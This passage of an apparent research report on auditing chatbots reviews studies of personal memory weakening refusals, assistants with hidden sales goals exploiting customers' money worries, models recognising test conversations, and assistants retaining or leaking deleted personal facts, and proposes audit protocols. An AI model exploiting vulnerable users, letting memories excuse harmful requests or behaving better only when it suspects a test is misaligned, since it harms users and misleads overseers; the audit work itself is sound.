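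No such request solves the payday loan problem. In the repetition, all 200 replies from the two OpenAI models and 958 of 1,000 from the others promoted a payday lender, by the researchers' count. Maier and colleagues argue that someone in financial distress is in no position to compare offers, and that safety training is the only remaining protection. They did not test their counter-prompts on this case, but their argument is reasonable, because a table of payday lenders would still send the user to one.

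The count of 200 out of 200 is uncertain because the software searched for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so it would also count a reply that warned against payday loans. The researchers checked 30 replies by hand and concluded that such errors affected less than 2 percent. But even if they found no errors, a sample of 30 can't rule out an error rate of nearly 10 percent. They also concluded that current models do not refuse such products by default, but they did not test any Claude model, and Claude was the one clear exception in the original study.

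### Crossing disclosures with ad categories

At a 2025 workshop, researchers asked 16 queer community members with technical backgrounds to look for harms in four imagined AI systems. Four participants examined a chatbot that chose ads using what people had told it about themselves. In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) report that this group worried about casino promotions for people who disclose a gambling problem and predatory financial products for people in debt. The group also raised the possibility of ads for conversion therapy. These were predictions about an imagined system, but an auditor could test similar pairings in ChatGPT.

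Under OpenAI's current rules, the most plausible cases involve ads that would pass review and requests that sound like ordinary shopping:

| The user mentions | and then asks about | An ad the rules could permit |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card debt | The best card for airline miles | A credit card or personal loan |
| A past gambling problem | A weekend in Las Vegas | A hotel room at a casino resort |
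| Recovery from an eating disorder | Quick low-calorie dinners | Fitness equipment or a dietary supplement |

As in the earlier example of football and debt advice, the auditor should test every combination, in this case every pairing of a disclosure with a request. One disclosure should be neutral, such as having just painted the kitchen. Each real problem should appear in two versions, once as a passing remark and once as the main subject of the conversation, because OpenAI treats these differently. Three problems in two versions plus the neutral remark make seven disclosures, and pairing each with three requests gives 21 kinds of conversation.

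Each account can have all 21 kinds of conversation in random order, so that differences between accounts affect each kind equally. The auditor must first turn off personalization and memory, or a debt mentioned on Monday could influence Tuesday's ads. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat would isolate conversations more simply, but it doesn't show ads. The accounts should be in the United States, where OpenAI accepts the widest range of financial and health ads.

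Auditors should also use each account to ask a few questions likely to attract ads, such as requests for recipes, to confirm that it receives ads at all. When OpenAI's ad test began, only some eligible users were receiving ads, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*. OpenAI might also mistake a new account for a teenager's and show it no ads.

The test would take 1,000 conversations of each kind, or 21,000 in all, about a sixth as many as the August audit. At that audit's ad frequency, the 1,000 conversations with a neutral remark would produce about 28 ads. If no ads appeared in the 1,000 conversations centered on serious debt, the auditor could conclude that OpenAI's safeguard works well for that wording. A single credit card ad in one of those conversations would show that the safeguard can fail. The auditor should save the whole conversation with each ad, since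 a loan offer under an answer that recommends a nonprofit credit counselor differs from the same offer under an answer that recommends borrowing.

The test would be weaker at comparing types of ads. If one ad in 20 were for a financial product, 1,000 conversations would contain one or two such ads, too few to show that mentioning debt had made them more common. Asking about credit cards should attract more of them, but then the result would apply only to people who ask about credit cards.

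The auditor also could not tell whether OpenAI's software or an advertiser's targeting had caused a difference, or how many real users disclose such problems before asking for something to buy. OpenAI could answer the second question from its own records. It could use software to search a sample of conversations for disclosures of debt, gambling and illness, count the ads that appeared beneath them, and publish the totals without revealing what anyone had written.

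## Test personas and assistants that remember their users

Turning off a chatbot's memory, as the proposed test of ChatGPT's ads requires, gives an auditor cleaner results but leaves out a feature that many people use. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) notes that most of the commercial assistants it reviewed turn memory on by default. With memory on, an assistant can use a fact from one conversation in an answer weeks later.

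Suppose a woman tells an assistant in March that she is recovering from an eating disorder, and in June asks it for a diet of 1,200 calories a day. If the assistant ignores her recovery, it gives her an ordinary diet plan that is acceptable for many adults but dangerous for her. This is a harmful combination of an answer and her circumstances, although the assistant has not personalized anything. If it remembers only that she likes strict rules, and writes her a harsher plan than a new user would get, she suffers a personalization-only harm. If it remembers her recovery, it could protect her by suggesting that she see her doctor first.

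A feed chooses from videos that already exist, so a reviewer can watch one and an auditor can look for it in other accounts. An assistant writes the diet plan once, for one person, and two identical accounts will rarely get the same words. The auditor therefore has to define a kind of answer, such as a diet plan with no warning, and label every answer by hand or with software. Let r(q, m) be the probability that the answer to request q, written with memory m, would do harm. Memory has made the request more dangerous if

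r(q, m) > r(q, no memory)

even if nothing in m is harmful.

### When harmless memories weaken refusals

In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this difference for requests an assistant should refuse. In one example, an assistant remembers that a user goes hiking, treats a malicious request as a question about campfires, and gives detailed instructions. The researchers call this "intent legitimation" because the memory leads the model to treat the user's intent as innocent.

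Their benchmark, PS-Bench, has three conditions:

- In the base condition, the assistant receives the same harmful requests with and without memories of ordinary conversations about work, hobbies and plans. The requests cover eight categories, including self-harm, financial crime and abuse.
- In the history condition, the researchers add harmless conversations on one theme: irritability, depression, disease, lack of money or loneliness.
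- In the persona condition, a language model rewrites harmful requests to suit a particular user's life. This produced 1,986 requests, each one sentence long and without the elaborate tricks that people use to get around safeguards.

They combined five language models with five memory systems and used software to judge whether each reply gave harmful help. The table shows the share of requests in the base condition that received harmful help.

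| Model | Without memory | With memory, lowest to highest of five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

Memory raised the average rate in all 25 combinations, by 3.7 to 21.9 percentage points. Guo and colleagues report these increases relative to each model's rate without memory, as 15.8 to 243.7 percent. GPT-4o-mini has the smallest increases partly because it already complied often without memory. Some categories changed much more than the average. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful help with 1 percent of self-harm requests without memory and 39.8 percent with one of the memory systems.

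In the history condition, with GPT-4o and one memory system, harmful compliance rose mainly where the added theme matched the request, such as money trouble and financial crime. It stayed level or fell for unrelated requests. This is evidence against the explanation that any extra text, whatever its topic, distracts a model from its safety training.

Without memory, the models handled the persona requests about as well as the ordinary ones, but they complied far more often when they had memory. The increase was largest for Deborah, a persona who has lost close relatives and friends and relies on the assistant for emotional support, and smallest for Evan, who mostly discusses daily routines. An auditor who tested only personas like Evan would seriously underestimate the risk.

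In the proposed fix, before answering, the assistant identifies any memories that might make the request seem justified, then adds a reminder to itself not to use personal information to excuse unsafe requests. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced harmful compliance by about 27 percent on average across three memory systems. For two of them, the rate fell to about 19.5 percent, below the 23.1 percent for the model without memory, so the reminder probably makes the model more cautious in general as well as undoing the effect of memory. Giving the same reminder to a model without memory would test this. Two systems remained about as good at recalling facts about the user, but the third's score fell by 19 percent on one measure and 37 percent on another.

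Guo and colleagues tested research systems built from models and memory software, not products that people use, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. They also sent each harmful request by itself, whereas a real user might build up to it over several messages.

### Assistants with a hidden sales goal

Memory can also give a company's assistant facts about a customer to exploit. Wu and colleagues' sponsored chatbots steered people in financial distress toward payday loans, but a model might push loans at everyone, regardless of their finances. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants use a customer's weakness to influence them. They studied facts disclosed in the same message, but an assistant with memory could presumably use facts from earlier messages.

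The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each. In one, an airline customer can take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The researchers asked each model 20 times which option it recommended, and kept the decision only if the model clearly favored one. They then told the model, in instructions the customer can't see, to get the customer to choose the other option. Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now."

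The design gives four rates at which replies use the customer's situation as pressure, and the researchers combined them as

targeting = (vulnerable, with goal − vulnerable, no goal) − (control, with goal − control, no goal)

If the goal makes the model pushier with everyone, the two brackets are equal and the result is zero.

The study collected 619,600 replies from 15 models. Fourteen of the models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used distress or money worries to do it. Among the nine open models, disclosing money trouble raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more than the control sentence did, and disclosing anxiety raised it by 6.7 points. Saying "I have nobody in my life to talk this through with" had no such effect. The models usually presented the cost as a saving or an investment when customers were short of money. In one reply, a model that had been told its goal was company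 policy talked a customer out of seeking a second opinion before spinal surgery.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could detect this from the conversation. They trained small language models on labeled replies to distinguish exploitative from ordinary sales pressure. The best model was right 79 percent of the time given only the reply, and 83 percent given the customer's message as well. General-purpose models without this training were right at most 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

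In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the disclosed sentence in the customer's message for its opposite and left the reply unchanged. In 4,226 cases, this changed whether the reply counted as exploitative. On those cases, a detector given only the reply did no better than chance, while one given both the message and the reply was right 96 percent of the time. A reviewer who reads an assistant's answers without knowing what the customer disclosed would have the same difficulty.

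An accuracy of 83 percent is too low for automatic enforcement. If one sales push in ten is exploitative and the detector is equally accurate on exploitative and acceptable pushes, about two flags in three would be false alarms. The detector also missed more cases when the customer was vulnerable, possibly because comforting and manipulative sentences share many of the same words.

Showing that the company ordered the behavior is even harder. When the instructions told the model to hide its goal, the detectors were barely better than chance at telling whether a push came from a hidden goal or from the model's own preference. Two people who judged 50 such replies were right 56 and 66 percent of the time. Training the detectors on several styles of hidden instruction helped considerably, but an auditor can't know which style a company uses.

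An auditor with test accounts can send both versions of the message to the same shop's assistant, which isn't possible when only reading other people's conversations. If the assistant exploited 20 percent of customers short of money and 10 percent of the others, the auditor would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with 200 conversations of each kind. That difference would show that the assistant treats vulnerable customers worse, which may be all a regulator needs, but it wouldn't show whether the shop told the assistant to do so.

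### What assistants store and share

An auditor needs to know where personal facts go before testing how an assistant uses them. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded the data that left the browser. Seventeen sent information to at least one outside company. Fifteen sent the conversation's address or identifier to advertising, analytics or social media services. Three of them (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable parts of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, which records what visitors see on a page.

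Seven of the chatbots offered a private mode, and the researchers found no conversation content or user identity going to outside companies in that mode. Jazlan and colleagues also describe an earlier audit, *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), which found that AI browser extensions shared web page content and users' prompts with trackers. These findings don't show that anyone used the data to choose an ad. But if a test account mentions a debt to a chatbot and later sees a loan offer on a news site, the auditor should check for this kind of data transfer.

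Jarin and colleagues tested what assistants remember about their users. In June and July 2026, they opened free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika for two invented people, each with 83 personal facts. The facts had unusual values, so that an assistant was unlikely to guess them. The researchers mentioned the facts while asking for help with ordinary tasks, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. They then deleted the chats, inspected each product's memory page and asked the assistant about every fact.

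ChatGPT had kept 67 of the 83 facts, but its memory page showed only 33. Claude had kept 26. Deleting everything did not always work, even after 48 hours. The table shows how often four of the assistants correctly answered direct questions about the facts.

| Assistant | Chats deleted, saved memory kept | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
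| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |

Some of what looks like hidden memory in ChatGPT may therefore be old chats that it had not fully deleted. The Copilot figures are odd because, in a second set of accounts where the personal facts came in pasted text containing words such as "remember", Copilot gave correct answers only 1.9 percent of the time after deletion. Deletion may have failed on some accounts and worked on others, but with only two personas it is hard to tell.

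An assistant can also reveal what it remembers about a user to other people. When Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails, it disclosed the stored fact they were testing for in 31.9 percent of attempts, although nobody had mentioned the fact in that conversation. The disclosed facts included a miscarriage and an immigration status.

### A protocol for a live assistant

An auditor can use these studies to design a test of the woman's diet question on a real product. The test needs two histories and two memory settings, which makes four groups of matched accounts.

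1. Write the harmful outcome down in advance. Here it is a diet plan that gives someone recovering from an eating disorder no warning.
2. Write five ordinary conversations, such as planning a trip or drafting an email. In one version the user mentions the eating disorder in passing. In the other, the same sentence mentions Italian lessons.
3. Hold these conversations over a week or two, with identical user messages apart from that sentence. Morosini and colleagues argue that fixed scripts make accounts "flat", but here a language model improvising each message would add differences between the groups.
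4. Turn memory off in half of the accounts with each history, and delete what they have stored.
5. Ask every account the same question in a new conversation, during the same few hours.
6. Only then ask each account what it remembers. Asking earlier would put the fact back into its history.
7. Have two people label every answer without telling them which group it came from.

Each account should get the question only once, because its first answer could influence the second. To measure random variation, the auditor needs many identical accounts instead of many repetitions in one. Suppose there are 20 in each group, and this many give the harmful answer:

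| History | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | 6 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Italian lessons | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

With memory on, mentioning the eating disorder reduced harmful answers from 14 to 6. A reduction this large would happen by chance only about 1.3 percent of the time. Memory protected most of these users, but six still got a dangerous plan from an assistant that had been told about their illness. If the numbers in the first column had been reversed, the audit would have found a personalization-only harm.

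The second column tests whether the off switch works. With memory off, the two groups should get similar answers, and a large gap would suggest that the product still used supposedly deleted information. Comparing the two settings for the Italian learners shows whether having any memory at all changes the answers.

Jarin and colleagues needed about 400 hours for 3,800 conversations. At that pace, this design's 480 conversations would take about 50 hours, not counting the final memory checks. They would produce only 80 answers to label, so people could read them all. The labelers would probably disagree sometimes. Jarin and colleagues' two reviewers almost always agreed on whether a reply revealed a fact, but Jiang and colleagues' reviewers agreed much less often on whether a reply exploited a customer. The labelers would also guess some accounts' groups, since an answer may mention the eating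 disorder.

### Testing the product or only the model

Many researchers test models through the developer interface, which lets software send thousands of questions cheaply. These interfaces lack the products' long-term memory, so researchers can't use them to test it. Jarin and colleagues had to automate the websites instead, and dropped Grok because its bot detection kept interrupting them.

The developer interface can also lack a product's safeguards. Before three German state elections in 2024, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, found that 45 to 60 percent of Gemini's election answers through the developer interface were inaccurate. But Gemini blocked such questions very effectively in the browser, so ordinary users would have seen few of those errors. The same year, PBS reported on a test in which four of five chatbots wrongly said that Nevada voters could not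 register in the last weeks before an election. Meta called the findings "meaningless" because the test did not mirror what its users see.

Companies have a reasonable point, especially about safeguards outside the model. Anthropic tested its models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on more than 600 questions about the 2026 US midterms, and they searched the web for 92 and 95 percent of them, respectively. Someone who tests the same models without a search tool will get older information and probably more errors.

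But a company should not be able to dismiss every test run through its developer interface, because other businesses use that interface to build their own assistants, and their customers get whatever safeguards those businesses add. An auditor making a claim about a product should test the product itself, then repeat a sample of the questions through the developer interface on the same day. If the answers are equally bad, the company can't blame the interface. Any difference between them roughly measures the effect of the product's safeguards.

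### Whether models recognize test users

A feed's recommender may detect a bot, but a language model can also detect that a conversation reads like a test and behave better as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. The scores of four open models imply that they would rate the test as more test-like about four times in five when given one transcript of each kind. However, the researchers had asked the models to judge, which is different from a model identifying a test unprompted.

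Simulated users are often easy to spot. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a judge could apparently tell simulated conversations from human ones about 89 percent of the time for the most convincing simulator, and 92 percent when Claude Opus 5 played the user. Length is one clue. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in 89 percent of real customer service chats, but in only 22.4 percent of simulated ones.

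Better simulation may solve part of this. In *PersonaForge* (2026), people trying to tell simulated users from real ones were right 51.6 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. But the study used only 64 transcripts, and the researchers had removed clues that a live assistant would still have, such as formatting and the number of messages.

There is less evidence on whether suspicion changes behavior. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous robot-control tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of episodes where its reasoning showed it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, or the most obviously dangerous tasks may have both looked like tests and been easier to refuse. In one episode, the model described its situation as a simulated evaluation but still poured the hazardous liquid.

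The most promising remedy is to start from real conversations. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took real sessions between programmers and coding assistants, cut them off partway, and had a language model continue as the user. A judge found these continuations about as realistic as the original sessions and clearly more realistic than scenarios written from scratch. In 900 audits, no model stated that it was being tested and five expressed uncertainty, though a model could suspect a test without saying so.

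An auditor of a live chatbot can't copy this exactly, because the chatbot generates its own replies from the start. But the auditor can base the user's messages on donated chats, keep them short and leave in the typing errors.

Matched accounts also give some protection against the assistant recognizing the test. If it recognizes all four groups as tests, it may give fewer harmful answers to each, but the groups' results could still differ. The risk of being misled is greater when the audit finds nothing, because the assistant may have answered more safely than it would with real users. New accounts with no history may also look more like tests than accounts with weeks of ordinary chat, which is another reason to compare the eating disorder accounts with the Italian learners rather than with blank accounts.

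### How quickly a result expires

Jiang and colleagues found that models from the same company can behave very differently. When openly told to push a goal, GPT-4.1-mini did so in 66.9 percent of replies, GPT-5.4-mini in 31.3 percent and GPT-6.1-sol in at most 2.1 percent. An auditor who tested only GPT-4.1-mini would greatly overestimate how often GPT-6.1-sol does this. But newer models aren't always safer, since the newest Gemini model in the study still exploited customers' distress and money worries, and did so more strongly than the open models did on average.

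Products can change during an audit. Meta AI and Perplexity both dropped long-term memory during Jarin and colleagues' study, so the researchers had to exclude them. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the US nonprofit States United, compared Google's AI answers in a private browsing session with those for an account that had a history of reading election skeptics. Around February 2, partway through the study, Google began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links. All 79 responses to the skeptic's account came after that date and were lists of links.

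Google's change could explain this by itself. But some private sessions received written answers again later in February. If the skeptic's account got only links on those days, its history might have affected what it received.

States United also found that factual errors fell to zero in early 2026, from 6.9 percent for Google and 8.2 percent for ChatGPT in autumn 2025. The improvement is probably real, but the second round covered three states instead of six, and a list of links contains few statements that could be wrong.

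An auditor should therefore report the dates, product and model name with every result, and plan from the start to test the next version. One way is to build twice as many accounts as the test needs and ask the diet question in only half of them. When the company releases a new model, the auditor can ask the same question in the other half, which have the same histories but no earlier answer that could influence the new one. Testing a few newly built accounts as well would show whether the age of the stored memories also matters.
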